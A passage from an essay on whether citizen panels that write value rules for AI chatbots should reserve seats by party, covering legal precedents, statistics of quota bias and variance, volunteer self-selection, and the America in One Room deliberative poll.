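But advocates have no vote on the panel. Voters can remove a legislator who represents them badly, but nobody elected the panel, so Republicans outside it can do nothing about a Democratic member who puts their case half-heartedly. Choosing members who hold the views themselves substitutes for that control. Advocates are also least useful on questions where no party has a position yet, such as whether a chatbot should help a teenager write a prayer. On those questions, panel members have to work out what people like themselves would think.

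A panel can include party supporters without becoming a negotiation. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Hendriks, Dryzek and Hunold (2007) used German cases to compare forums of partisans with forums of lay citizens. By partisans they meant people such as key stakeholders, not necessarily party members. The lay forums rated well on deliberative capacity, though they could fall short on other measures. A panel with a party quota is still a lay forum in this sense, because its party supporters have no organization to report to. It would become a partisan forum if the parties picked the members.

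A quota for the "main camps" can also shut people out. Sheppard (2021), in *Carney v. Adams*, points out that nearly 25% of Delaware's citizens were unaffiliated or supported a minor party, and that the state's constitution barred all of them from serving as judges on its three highest courts. On a panel of 100, giving each main party fifty seats would likewise exclude the one American in ten who leans toward neither. Reserving about ten seats for this group would solve most of the problem, but supporters of a party with 1% of the vote could expect one seat at best, and they would share the ten with people who have little interest in politics.

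A looser alternative is to cap each party at half the seats. A cap excludes nobody in advance, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a place. A panel of 50 Democrats and 50 independents who lean Democratic would satisfy it.

A recruiter can check only one part of the argument before the draw, the claim that other quotas fail to bring in every political camp. Party quotas added little in the British simulation by Kalayci and colleagues, where the pool had no political skew to correct, but conservatives were slower to join NORC's American panel. The recruiter can ask volunteers their party when they sign up, simulate the demographic lottery a few hundred times and count the Republicans on each simulated panel. If nearly all the panels come close to the Republican share of the population, this argument gives no reason for a party quota.

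### Durability

A developer may care more about whether the panel's rules last than about fairness. A political camp that had no part in writing the rules has little reason to defend them, and in a democracy it will probably win power at some point. If its members had held seats on the panel, the argument goes, it would be more likely to keep the rules.

Sheppard recounts, for example, that Democrats in Delaware's legislature wanted to create a state supreme court in 1951 and Republicans opposed it. To win them over, legislators required that neither party hold more than a bare majority of the seats and that the rest go to the other major party. Both parties kept the arrangement for some seventy years.

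But Delaware's Republicans bargained as a party, through legislators who could deliver its consent. Forty Republicans chosen by lottery can't promise anything on behalf of Republican leaders, who may never have heard of the panel. The reply that seats go to people, not organizations, helped the argument from fair influence but weakens this one. A developer who mainly wanted protection from a future government would do better to negotiate with party leaders, though the result would be a different kind of body.

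Even giving a party seats on an institution may not protect the institution from that party. When Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 to enforce competition and consumer law, it allowed no party more than three of the five seats. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that President Trump, a Republican, fired the two Democratic commissioners in 2025 and left their seats vacant, so that only Republicans remained. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he could remove a commissioner without cause.

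Voting rules might help. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could require a supermajority, so that an agency with a bare partisan majority needs a vote from the other side, or a quorum, so that it can't act with too many seats empty. A value panel could adopt similar rules and refuse to vote unless, say, 30 members of each party are present. But either party's members could then block a vote by staying home. The developer could also repeal the rule as easily as it adopted it.

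Another drawback of reserving seats for the sake of durability is that it rewards power. A camp supported by 5% of the public with no prospect of office would get nothing, while one that threatened to scrap the rules would get more. The volunteers a company turns away on this basis have no reason to find it fair, even though the company may find it prudent.

Some critics would expect a party quota to deepen partisan division on the panel. A member who knows she holds a Republican seat may feel bound to defend the Republican line, and reporters may treat the panel's votes as a contest between the parties. The losing side would then be more eager to overturn the result. Organisers can reduce the risk by asking about party among a dozen other screening questions and never telling members which quota they filled. This is harder if decisions require support from each party, because someone must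 then count the votes by party, but coded ballot papers would keep party labels out of the discussion.

Evidence from federal agencies suggests that most of the division on panels with party quotas comes from division between the parties themselves. In *Partisan Balance With Bite*, Feinstein and Hemel (2018) studied 23 agencies where the law limits any one party to a bare majority, using campaign donations to estimate the ideology of 578 appointees between 1979 and 2014. Until the early 1990s, the limits had at most a modest effect on an agency's range of views. Jimmy Carter often filled the other party's seats with moderate Republicans, and Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush often chose centrist or conservative Democrats. From the mid-1990s, the views of appointees from the other party differed much more from the president's. Feinstein and Hemel attribute the change to the parties having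 sorted into a liberal one and a conservative one.

If party seats created division on their own, the gap should have been wide from the start. But appointed commissioners are professionals, so experiments on politically mixed groups of ordinary people are a better guide to how a panel would behave.

### Better judgment

People overlook mistakes in conclusions they like. Suppose a panel of Democrats drafts a rule telling a chatbot to use neutral terms for policies, and gives "gun safety laws" as an example. They may sincerely think the phrase is neutral, but a Republican would notice at once that it is the Democrats' name for gun control. A panel of Republicans could make the same mistake with "death tax", their party's name for the estate tax.

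A one-sided panel may also move further in the direction it already leaned as its members deliberate. Feinstein and Hemel discuss this tendency, which social psychologists call group polarization. If 90 of 100 members start out thinking that chatbots lecture too much, they may end up banning warnings that most of them would originally have kept. Members from another camp can interrupt that process if they speak up and the others listen.

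Feinstein and Hemel show that party limits now produce agencies with more varied views, but they acknowledge that they did not test whether such agencies make better decisions. Their historical finding also shows that party is sometimes a poor guide to who will spot an error. In 1978, a president could fill every Republican seat with people who mostly agreed with him. A recruiter could do the same by accident on a new subject such as AI, where supporters of different parties may not yet hold distinct views.

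Political balance can also produce false answers to questions of fact. Suppose a panel has to decide how a chatbot should answer a user who asks whether violent crime rose last year. Half the members believe it rose by 20%, and the other half believe, in line with reliable figures, that it fell by 10%. If they compromise halfway, the chatbot will report a 5% rise, which is false even though each side gave up the same amount.

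The developer can avoid this by taking the figure from statisticians and asking the panel how the chatbot should present it, for instance how bluntly to correct a user who is wrong. The two tasks can't always be separated. Someone has to choose between counting crimes reported to the police and counting crimes that people mention in surveys, and the choice may favor one side. Brown argues that attempts to remove politics from scientific advice tend to end in fights over what counts as political. Although a mixed panel still shouldn't vote on the number, it is useful here because its members will notice that a choice has been presented as a plain fact.

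Brown would balance committees by social and professional perspectives, and for many rules this catches mistakes better than balancing by party. A nurse and a patient with a chronic illness will probably notice more problems in a rule about how much medical detail a chatbot should give than two extra Republicans would. Party quotas are useful where the likely mistakes are political, as with the wording about guns.

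This argument also calls for fewer seats than the others. One confident person can point out that "gun safety" is a loaded phrase, although several are safer, since a lone dissenter may keep quiet. A few dissenters, with less than half the seats, could also monitor the company. Feinstein and Hemel describe the theory that minority-party commissioners monitor agencies for Congress and raise the alarm when one strays. Members of a value panel could likewise tell outsiders if company staff slanted the briefing papers.

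### Three difficult panels

**The parties swap positions.** Suppose a panel has 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans, and that 80% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans favor strict regulation of AI when recruitment ends in March. Party leaders then trade positions, voters follow, and by September the percentages have reversed. The panel has 50 supporters of strict regulation in March and 50 in September, whether its members change their minds along with everyone else or study the subject and keep their views. If the two parties are the same size, the panel matches the public in both cases.

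When the parties are unequal in size, swapping their positions changes overall public support. If a panel had 70 Democrats and 30 Republicans, in proportion to the public, support would start at 62% in both groups. After the swap, it would be 38% among the public but still 62% on a panel whose members had not changed their minds. The panel might be right to disagree with the public, having thought about the subject for longer, but its organisers could no longer present its vote as what each party's supporters want.

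A party's change of position most weakens the argument that the rules will last, because the Republicans on the panel approved the rules in good faith and their party now campaigns against them. The argument that reserved seats improve the panel's judgment is hardly affected, because the members still disagree with one another. Replacing members requires care, however. If a Republican who opposed regulation drops out in October, the next Republican on the list will probably support it. The replacement keeps the party balance but changes the balance of opinion, which the recruiter can avoid only by having also asked volunteers about regulation.

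A party quota doesn't guarantee seats to each faction within a party. Suppose Democrats broadly agree on limits for chatbots that act as companions to teenagers, while Republicans split evenly between religious conservatives who want a ban and libertarians who want no rules. If both Republican factions volunteer at the same rate, a lottery for 45 Republican seats will usually give each faction between 16 and 29. But if libertarians are much keener to join a panel about technology, they could take nearly all 45 seats, and the panel would still look balanced by party.

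In that case, none of the arguments supports a quota based on party alone. The religious wing has had no fair influence, it may take over the party in a few years and reject the rules, and nobody on the panel is looking for the mistakes its members would have noticed. The recruiter should ask volunteers about the dispute itself and make sure both wings have seats. A party quota does little harm here, but it can make organisers wrongly confident that they have dealt with politics.

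Suppose a town where 90% of residents support one party and 10% support another wants a panel of 40 to write rules for a chatbot that answers residents' questions. Proportional seats would give the large party 36 and the small one four. Equal seats would give each party 20, so a supporter of the small party would have nine times as much representation as a supporter of the large one. Fair influence can't justify that difference. Four seats would be fair for the small party, but a lottery might easily give it only one or two, which is some reason to reserve the four.

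Durability is a reason to include the small party even though it will not win the town, because it may govern the state, and a state government can often overrule a town. Better judgment is a reason to include enough of its members that they will speak up, perhaps six or eight. They should not also get a veto, which would let a tenth of the town block everything. With nine residents in ten on the same side, most of the town's arguments will be within the large party, perhaps between homeowners and tenants or between neighborhoods. The recruiter should base most of the quotas on those divisions.

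American law allows some protection for small parties in places where one party dominates. The Sixth Circuit cites *Hechinger v. Martin* (1976), in which judges upheld guaranteed representation for political minorities on the city council of Washington, D.C. Democrats now win about nine in ten of the city's votes for president. But supporters of the dominant party may be tempted to call themselves independents to get a reserved seat.

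### When an American government picks by party

A government that reserves seats by party treats people differently because of their political associations, which the First Amendment protects. The main precedents concern patronage, the practice of giving public jobs to a party's supporters. In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), the Supreme Court limited the firing of public employees for belonging to the wrong party. In *Branti v. Finkel* (1980), the Court asked whether party affiliation is an appropriate requirement for doing the job effectively, and this became the test. In *Rutan v. Republican Party of Illinois* (1990), it extended the protection to hiring, promotion and transfer.

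To keep its top courts politically balanced, Delaware allowed only members of the two major parties to sit on them. James Adams, a lawyer who had left the Democratic Party, sued, and in 2019 the federal appeals court for the region, the Third Circuit, ruled for him. It reasoned that governments may choose policymakers by party so that elected officials have loyal staff, but that judges are supposed to be independent. Two other federal appeals courts had treated judges as policymakers. A value panel resembles the judges more than the staff, because its members owe the governor no loyalty. A government defending a party quota would therefore have to justify it by the need for political balance, not loyalty.

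The Supreme Court set the ruling aside without deciding that issue. According to SCOTUSblog's *Court throws out challenge to Delaware rules on bipartisanship in judiciary* (2020), the justices found unanimously in *Carney v. Adams* that Adams had no right to sue, because he had not shown that he was "able and ready" to apply for a judgeship. Justice Sonia Sotomayor added that Delaware's two rules might deserve different treatment. Many public bodies limit how many seats one party can hold, but far fewer reserve the remaining seats for the other major party, which is arguably a greater burden on freedom of association.

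Adams then applied for five judgeships and sued again. The dispute ended in early 2023, as Delaware Public Media's *Delaware settles for a split decision in lawsuit* (2023) reports. ABA Journal's *Delaware's major-party requirement for judges on top state courts won't be enforced* reports that the governor conceded that the major-party rule violated the First Amendment, and that the ceiling stayed in force. Because the case was settled, it set no precedent for other states.

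Michigan's commission, which also reserves seats by party, fared better in court. In *Daunt v. Benson*, Republicans argued that giving five seats to people outside the major parties and only four to Republicans discriminated against the Republican viewpoint. The Sixth Circuit disagreed because the five had no common viewpoint, the two major parties together held eight of the 13 seats, and a map needed votes from all three groups. The judges said that a commission of 100 with only two seats for members of the major parties would look more like discrimination. They also upheld the exclusion of recent candidates, party officers, lobbyists and some of their relatives, noting that nobody has a fundamental right to be a commissioner. In May 2021, the same court affirmed the dismissal of the case, according to Loyola Law School's *Daunt v. Benson*.

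Michigan's design therefore seems the safer model for a state that wants a panel on AI values, because it reserves seats for people who belong to neither major party, which Delaware's rules for its courts did not do. None of these cases involved a panel of ordinary people who only give advice, so a state that adopted a party quota would still take some legal risk.

The 2026 ruling on the FTC, *Trump v. Slaughter*, concerned the firing of officials, not how they are chosen. The Congressional Research Service explains that the ruling applies to agencies with executive power, such as the power to issue binding regulations or sue in the government's name. Advisory panels have no such power, so the ruling doesn't make party quotas for them unlawful. On federal commissions that do have it, limiting each party's seats now does little to keep the parties balanced if the president can dismiss the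 other party's members and leave their seats empty.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 also requires the membership of each federal advisory committee to be "fairly balanced" in its viewpoints and in relation to the committee's work. Brown expects the act would cover a citizen forum sponsored by the federal government. The act doesn't mention parties, and for some committees Congress has forbidden agencies to consider political affiliation at all. Judges seldom enforce the balance requirement because they have found little in its wording to apply. An agency could probably defend a panel with or without party quotas, unless a specific law settled the matter.

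### When a company picks by party

The First Amendment restrains governments, so a volunteer whom an AI company turns away for being a Democrat can't bring the claim that Adams brought. The advisory committee act doesn't apply either, unless the government set up the panel to advise its officials. A company can reserve 45 seats for each party, or leave out independents, without showing that the quota serves a vital interest. Other laws may still matter. European data protection law, for example, treats political opinions as sensitive information, and a company that records them will usually need the volunteers' explicit consent. If a government agency commissions the panel or tells the company whom to choose, the First Amendment may apply.

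This freedom also removes a safeguard. Michigan's voters approved their commission's quotas, and opponents had two chances to argue against them before an appeals court. People who object to a company's quotas have neither option. They can judge the choice only if the company publishes how many seats it reserved for each group, how it measured party, and its reasons for both.

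## What a party quota does to a panel's answers

Suppose that 60% of the people who volunteer for a panel are Democrats, 30% are Republicans and 10% are independents, in a country that is 45% Democratic, 45% Republican and 10% independent. A lottery among the volunteers will usually seat far too many Democrats, and the panel's answers will move toward theirs. A party quota removes that error, which can be large. The quota would help even if the volunteers matched the country exactly, because it stops the lottery from seating 52 Democrats on one panel of 100 and 38 on the next, but this benefit is usually small.

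### Bias and luck

Bias is the average error that a panel's make-up causes. For each group g, let s(g) be its share of the seats, w(g) its share of the population and p(g) the share of its members who support a proposal. If panel members think like the rest of their group, then

bias = Σ [s(g) − w(g)] × p(g), with the sum taken over every group g.

An example panel has 60 Democrats, 30 Republicans and 10 independents, which is 15 Democrats too many and 15 Republicans too few. Independents have the right number of seats, so they don't affect the bias. The panel considers two proposals. Item A is government involvement in AI, which 79% of Democrats, 68% of Republicans and 69% of independents support in a real survey. Item B is invented and more partisan, with support of 30%, 70% and 50%. The bias is 0.15 × 79 − 0.15 × 68, or about 1.7 points, on item A and 0.15 × 30 − 0.15 × 70, or −6 points,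 on item B. In a case like this, the size of the bias is the surplus share of seats multiplied by the party gap, the difference in percentage points between Democrats' and Republicans' support for the same statement.

A six-point difference in support can change a decision. The country is evenly split on item B, so a panel with 45 members from each party has about a 46% chance of giving it more than 50 votes. The lopsided panel has about an 8% chance. The 1.7-point difference on item A doesn't matter under majority rule, because about three quarters of either panel will support it, but it could matter if adoption required 75%.

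Luck causes error even when the pool is representative, because two draws will pick different people. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far a draw typically lands from the true figure. For a plain lottery of n people, the variance is P(1 − P)/n, where P is support in the whole population. If the recruiter instead draws from each party separately, in proportion to its size, then

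stratified variance = (1/n) × Σ w(g) × p(g) × [1 − p(g)].

A party quota removes the variance between groups, (1/n) × Σ w(g) × [p(g) − P]². Chance still determines which Republicans get seats, but no longer how many. If every group supports a proposal equally, the variance between groups is zero and the quota doesn't reduce chance error.

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Support in the population | 73.05% | 50% |
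| Expected support on the lopsided panel | 74.70% | 44% |
| Bias of the lopsided panel | +1.65 points | −6 points |
| Standard error, plain lottery for 100 seats | 4.44 points | 5.00 points |
| Standard error, stratified by party | 4.40 points | 4.63 points |

On item A, stratifying improves accuracy about as much as adding one or two people to the panel. On item B, it helps as much as adding about 17 people, which is useful but less important than removing the bias. A larger panel also reduces chance error, but not bias. With 400 seats, the standard error of a plain lottery on item B would fall to 2.5 points, but a pool with the same skew would still shift the answer by 6 points.

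A recruiter can therefore estimate how much a quota would change a panel's answers before adopting it. If Democrats are three points over their share, Republicans are three points under, and the party gap on similar questions is about 10 points, the quota corrects an error of 0.3 points, which is too small to detect on a panel of 100.

### Opinions that nobody has measured

The estimate requires a party gap, and there may be no survey that measures one for a new question about chatbots. Members may also form their opinions only after hearing from experts. Benadè, Gölz and Procaccia (2019), in *No Stratification Without Representation*, asked whether stratifying can help represent a group of like-minded people whom the recruiter can't identify. They point out that bad luck matters more for such groups than for demographic ones. Later panels will tend to make up for one with too few women,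 but if a panel on abortion has too few people with a certain view on the issue, a later panel on energy won't repair the decision.

Stratifying provably carries almost no risk of making a panel less representative than a plain lottery would. Suppose a panel of k people is drawn from a population of n, everyone has the same chance of selection, and each stratum is large enough to expect at least one seat. Then, with a suitable method of rounding fractional seats, the variance in the number of seats that go to any group is at most (n − 1)/(n − k) times the variance under a plain lottery. For the Irish Citizens' Assembly, which had 99 members, that factor is about 1.00003. Stratifying can reduce the variance by much more than this, and the reduction grows as the hidden opinion becomes more concentrated in some strata than in others. No other method that gives everyone an equal chance is better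 for every possible group.

The theorem assumes that everyone the lottery picks agrees to serve, so it covers only the effects of chance, not those of a skewed pool.

Benadè and colleagues simulated panels of 50 using the 2014 and 2016 General Social Survey, a survey of American adults. They first stratified at random by combinations of 14 background traits, including party identification. Most of these attempts improved accuracy by about as much as adding one seat to the panel. One of the three researchers then designed strata by hand for each year, using the background traits and the answers to five attitude questions, without knowing which five other questions the team would use for the test. This improved the representation of all five test opinions, in several cases by as much as adding more than four seats. Stratifying only by gender and race helped less, and for one opinion it did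 slightly worse than a plain lottery.

Party was useful for predicting some opinions but not others. It was the best single predictor of whether people favored police permits for gun buyers, a ban on racial discrimination in selling homes, and special government help for Black Americans. Two questions in the 2014 data were closer to what a chatbot panel might discuss: whether a college should fire a Communist teacher, and whether a library should remove a book by a Muslim clergyman who preaches hatred of the United States. Among background traits, education was the strongest predictor of both answers. Opinion on offensive speech may have become more partisan since then, but the education quota that most panels already have could affect their answers about what a chatbot may say more than a party quota would.

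Guessing which questions are partisan is also hard. The researcher who designed the strata learned that one hidden question was whether people thought their federal income tax was too high. He treated it as a political issue and relied more heavily on party, but the new strata did slightly worse than his general-purpose ones.

### Correcting for who volunteers

Usually only 2 to 5% of people are willing to serve when organisers write to them, according to Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*. They propose estimating how likely each volunteer was to accept, and giving the less likely ones a better chance in the lottery. If 4% of city graduates accept and 1% of rural residents without a degree do, a rural volunteer gets four times a graduate volunteer's chance of selection from the pool. An invited person of either type then has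 the same chance of ending up on the panel.

Organisers have information about the people who accepted the invitation but not about those who didn't respond. Flanigan and colleagues therefore compare the pool of volunteers with a survey of the general population. They model a person's chance of volunteering as a baseline probability multiplied by one factor for each trait, such as age group or education level, and estimate the baseline and factors that best explain the difference between the pool and the survey respondents.

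They tried the method on Climate Assembly UK, which had 110 seats. Its organisers had written to 30,000 households, and 1,715 people volunteered. People who were highly educated, older, urban, male or not white were more likely to volunteer. Under the corrected lottery, each group's expected number of seats was within one of its proportional share. In a simulation with the same number of letters, the lottery gave everyone nearly the same chance of being selected. The older selection software gave some people less than half of a fair chance and others 1.3 times a fair chance.

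If the survey records party, this method can also improve the choice of members within a party. A quota fixes how many Republicans serve, while the corrected lottery favors the kinds of Republicans who seldom volunteer. But the lottery can correct only for traits that both the survey and the sign-up form record, and it can't make up for a shortage of volunteers. Proportionally, people "not at all concerned" about climate change should have had 6.5 seats at Climate Assembly UK, but only four were in the pool. The organisers would have had to send far more letters to seat enough of them.

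### Untypical members of a party

The formula for bias assumes that the Republicans on a panel think like Republicans elsewhere. If v(g) is the level of support among members of group g who volunteer, a quota that gets every party's share right still leaves

remaining bias = Σ w(g) × [v(g) − p(g)].

Suppose that 68% of Republicans support item A but only 60% of Republican volunteers do. On the lopsided panel, the surplus of Democrats raises support by 1.7 points and the 30 untypical Republicans lower it by 2.4, so the result is less than one point too low. A quota that raises the number of Republicans to 45 removes the first error but increases the second to 3.6 points, which makes the panel's answer less accurate. The quota still clearly helps on item B, where the party gap is 40 points. If Republican volunteers are again eight points less supportive than other Republicans, it reduces the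 total error from 8.4 points to 3.6.

American election polls may have had this problem. In 2020, national polls from the last two weeks of the campaign overstated Joe Biden's lead by an average of 3.9 points. *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues, 2022), a report by pollsters and scholars for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, describes two ways refusals could have caused the error. Too few Republicans may have answered, or the Republicans who answered may have been less loyal to Donald Trump than those who refused. A party quota would fix only the first problem.

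When the task force adjusted polls to reproduce the actual result, it needed more Republicans, fewer Democrats, and a larger margin for Trump in the 2016 vote than the election had produced. This could be because the Trump voters who answered polls were atypical, or because the people who voted in both elections had favored Trump more in 2016 than that year's whole electorate did. Clinton and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell which explanation is right without knowing how the people who refused to be polled had voted.

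Telephone polls give more direct evidence that the parties differ in willingness to answer. *Reluctant Republicans?* (2022) used poll records from 12 states that covered both participants and people who didn't take part. After controlling for age and other traits, it found that likely Democrats were three percentage points more likely to cooperate than likely Republicans and six points more likely than likely independents. If panels follow the same pattern, independents may be the hardest group to recruit.

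Pollsters have since adjusted more for politics, and their errors have shrunk but not disappeared. Anchorage Daily News' *How did 2024 election polls fare?* (2024) reports that state polls underestimated Trump's margin by 2.7 points in 2024, compared with 4.2 in 2020. Pew Research Center acknowledges in *Why and how we’re weighting surveys for past presidential vote* that its polls understated Trump's support in 2024 even though they already adjusted for party, so matching the parties' shares was evidently not enough. The survey company SSRS has suggested that willingness to answer may depend on more than party and past vote.

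A value panel takes much more time than a poll, often a whole weekend or several, so its volunteers may be even less typical. Republicans who distrust technology companies may be the least willing to spend a weekend advising one, and they may also differ from other Republicans on what a chatbot should say. To check, the recruiter can put a few questions from a good national survey on the sign-up form, including one about trust in technology companies, and compare each party's volunteers with that party's respondents in the survey. If the differences are large, a quota on trust may help more than extra seats for either party.

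### Claiming another party's seat

The AAPOR task force found no evidence that poll respondents lied about supporting Trump. But poll respondents gain nothing by lying, whereas volunteers for a panel may gain a seat. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a ten-person panel on climate policy that reserves two seats for people who are less concerned about climate change. Only four of its 100 volunteers are less concerned. Each of the other 96 has about an 8% chance of being picked if everyone answers honestly. If one of them pretends to be less concerned, that person becomes one of five people competing for two seats, and their chance rises to 40%.

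People gain less by lying about party, because the groups are closer in size. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer in the proportions of the lopsided pool, and the recruiter reserves 45 seats for each party and 10 for independents. An honest Democrat has a 7.5% chance of a seat, and a Democrat who claims to be a Republican has about 15%. If 30 of the 600 Democrats lie, they will take about four of the 45 Republican seats on average, which moves the panel's answer on item B by about 1.6 points. Without the quota, the error would be 6 points, so a party quota can still help despite a modest amount of lying. Lying may do more damage to the discussion, since people who lie to get onto a panel probably have strong views and plan to voice them.

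Members of an under-represented group must have a better chance of selection than other people if a panel is to seat the right number of them, so no selection method can do this and also remove the incentive to join the group falsely. Some methods make that incentive stronger. Flanigan and colleagues tested Leximin, a widely used algorithm that raises the lowest chance of selection as far as possible. In the worst case, a single volunteer could guarantee selection by giving a false answer, and in tests on real pools, enlarging the pool did not fix this. Algorithms that hold down the highest chances are much harder to exploit with false answers as the pool grows, but in all eight pools they left at least one volunteer with no chance of selection. *Maximally Random Sortition* describes a method that gives every panel that meets the quotas the same chance. Under certain assumptions about the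 pool, this method is about as hard to exploit with false answers as any method can be.

Flanigan and colleagues also suggest recruiting more volunteers, and expect that even doubling today's pools would help substantially. They also suggest dropping quotas on traits that strongly affect who volunteers. This would not make sense for party, because a skewed pool is the main reason to have a party quota. A recruiter can instead check party registration records in states that have them, and avoid announcing which party is short of volunteers.

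### Fewer volunteers to choose from

Each added quota reduces the number of panels the lottery can draw, and separate quotas don't control how traits combine. If almost all the young volunteers are Democrats, the software can meet quotas for both age and party by filling the young seats with Democrats and the Republican seats with older people. Any difference of opinion between young and old will then look like a difference between the parties. Quotas for combinations of traits would prevent this, but Ebadian and Micha (2024) note in *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* that there can be too many of these quotas to meet at once.

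Tight quotas can also leave little room for chance in the lottery. *Maximally Random Sortition* compares selection methods on real pools from Britain, Canada, Australia and other countries. In at least half of the 47 pools on which every method could run, the volunteer most likely to be chosen was certain or almost certain of a seat, whichever method the organisers used. Such people usually have a rare combination of traits that the panel needs. If the panel needs a young Republican and the only one in the pool is an AI enthusiast, the organisers have to select her.

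Leaving out a party quota also risks a panel with the wrong party balance. In another test, *Maximally Random Sortition* dropped the quotas for one trait at a time and measured how often the panel met them anyway. For Leximin and a related algorithm, the chance was often zero. In their standard form, these algorithms choose from a fairly short list of panels, and sometimes no panel on the list met the dropped quotas. Choosing evenly among all possible panels avoided this problem. A recruiter who decides against a party quota should therefore check the party balance of the panels that the software can produce.

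### Weighting instead of reserving seats

Pollsters usually correct a party imbalance by weighting the answers afterwards rather than turning people away, and a developer that collects separate ratings of chatbot answers can do the same. On the lopsided panel, each Democrat would count as 0.75 of a person (45 divided by 60), each Republican as 1.5 and each independent as one. If the members are typical of their parties, weighting removes all 6 points of bias on item B. But the standard error is 4.87 points, compared with 4.63 under a quota, because the result depends more heavily on only 30 Republicans.

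Weighting makes the standard error rise steeply as a group shrinks. In a panel of 85 Democrats, five Republicans and ten independents, each Republican would count as nine people. The standard error on item B would be 9.6 points, about the same as for a random sample of 27 people. Like a quota, weighting also magnifies the views of untypical volunteers.

Many pollsters now weight by past vote as well as by party. Pew Research Center began doing so in June 2025, using official records to establish which members of its panel had voted. Earlier research had suggested that weighting by past vote might make polls less accurate, but new studies in May 2025 found that it tended to help or at least did no harm. According to YouGov, it can also help separate a real change in opinion from a change in which party's supporters feel like answering. AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025)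 notes that most people voted the same way in 2024 as in 2020, so a pollster who knew who would turn out and how they had voted last time could have predicted the result almost perfectly. The task force warns, however, that using past vote well is not straightforward in practice.

Presidential elections are an extreme case for both formulas above. If 95% of Democrats, 5% of Republicans and half of independents support a candidate, balancing a sample of 100 by party cuts the standard error from 5.0 points to 2.6. This helps explain the observation in ABC7 New York's *2024 polls were accurate but still underestimated Trump* that balancing samples by past vote and other political traits tends to produce fewer outliers than chance alone would. Developers are unlikely to get the same benefit on questions about chatbots, because few of those questions will have a 90-point party gap and nobody has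 a voting record on them.

If the panel meets to discuss rules, developers could weight the final vote, but as Benadè and colleagues put it, "a representative's influence on a debate cannot be weighted." Suppose the panel with five Republicans splits into ten tables of ten people to draft rules. At least five tables will have no Republican. If the people at one of those tables propose that chatbots say "gun safety laws", they may not notice that this is the Democrats' phrase. Giving Republicans' votes more weight might defeat the proposal in the final vote, but it can't supply the neutral wording that a Republican at the table might have suggested.

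## What happens when a party-balanced sample deliberates

A quota sets a panel's makeup at the start, but members may change their opinions after a weekend of hearing experts and arguing. America in One Room brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019, and 523 completed it. On several of the most partisan questions in American politics, support within one party rose or fell by about 40 percentage points.

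### The weekend in Dallas

The event was a Deliberative Poll, a method that surveys a random sample, lets its members discuss the issues, and then surveys them again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure and the immediate results. Participants first rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). The proposals covered immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Participants then received a briefing with the strongest arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views and an advisory committee had checked the briefing for balance.

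In Dallas, the organisers randomly assigned people to groups of about 13, which stayed together all weekend. The groups alternated between 90-minute discussions and plenary sessions, where they questioned experts who disagreed with one another. Trained moderators tried to cover the arguments on both sides without revealing their own views, and neutral fact checkers answered further questions. At the end, participants confidentially rated the same proposals again. They took no votes, and nobody asked the groups to agree. A control group of 844 people answered both questionnaires without receiving a briefing or joining a discussion.

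The briefings did not link proposals to parties or candidates, and the organisers tried to keep the words "Democrat", "Republican", "Trump" and "Obama" out of both the written materials and the discussions.

### How closely the sample matched voters

NORC drew both groups from its standing panel. Participedia's *America in One Room* (2022), an entry in a public database of participation projects, lists party identification among the traits that the stratified sample was designed to balance, along with age, gender, race, education and geography. The targets came from two national surveys, so the aim was to match each party's share of the population rather than give the parties equal numbers. The entry doesn't give the number of seats for each party, so party may have been a stratum in its own right or a trait that recruiters considered more loosely.

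The sample was roughly proportional, with a tilt toward Democrats. Fishkin and colleagues' breakdown of feelings about the other party covers 178 Democrats and 120 Republicans, excluding leaners. A later paper, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024), compares the participants with the control group, whose voting intentions in 2020 came close to the actual result. The share of Republicans was five points lower among participants, and the share of Democrats was three points higher. People with no education beyond high school were also under-represented, by 11 points.

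Willingness to travel probably explains much of this. According to Participedia, NORC randomly divided its sample into a group to invite and a control group. In the first group, 2,741 people completed the questionnaire, and the organisers assembled the 526 participants from those willing to come. People in the control group only had to fill in forms. Random assignment therefore can't guarantee that the participants and the control group were alike, because only the participants were also selected for their willingness to attend.

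The party skew would not have distorted the totals much. If the parties were 40 points apart on a proposal, with independents halfway between, the skew would shift overall support by about 1.6 points. It matters even less for changes within each party, which are the event's most interesting results.

A later edition for first-time voters did not select participants by party, as far as its published description shows. It started from a sample of the country's high schools, which Participedia reports the organisers refined by race, gender, location and socioeconomic status. Leaving party out is reasonable for 18-year-olds, many of whom have had little time to become attached to one.

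### Changes of opinion

Fishkin and colleagues concentrate on proposals that showed what they call extreme partisan polarization. A proposal qualified if at least 15% of Democrats began at one end of the 0-to-10 scale and at least 15% of Republicans began at the other. Most members of each party who took a position also had to be on the same side as their party's extreme group. Of the 47 proposals, 26 qualified. The table shows average ratings for nine of them, again with leaners left out.

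| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Distance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3, 2.4 | 7.1, 4.7 | 3.8, 2.3 |
| Keep protections for people brought to the US illegally as children (DACA) | 8.7, 9.3 | 4.6, 6.1 | 4.1, 3.1 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2, 8.6 | 4.2, 6.2 | 2.9, 2.4 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.9, 1.8 | 7.5, 5.7 | 5.7, 3.9 |
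| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 8.3, 6.3 | 3.3, 2.6 | 5.1, 3.8 |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | 6.8, 3.5 | 2.7, 1.4 | 4.1, 2.2 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1, 7.9 | 3.5, 3.0 | 4.6, 5.0 |
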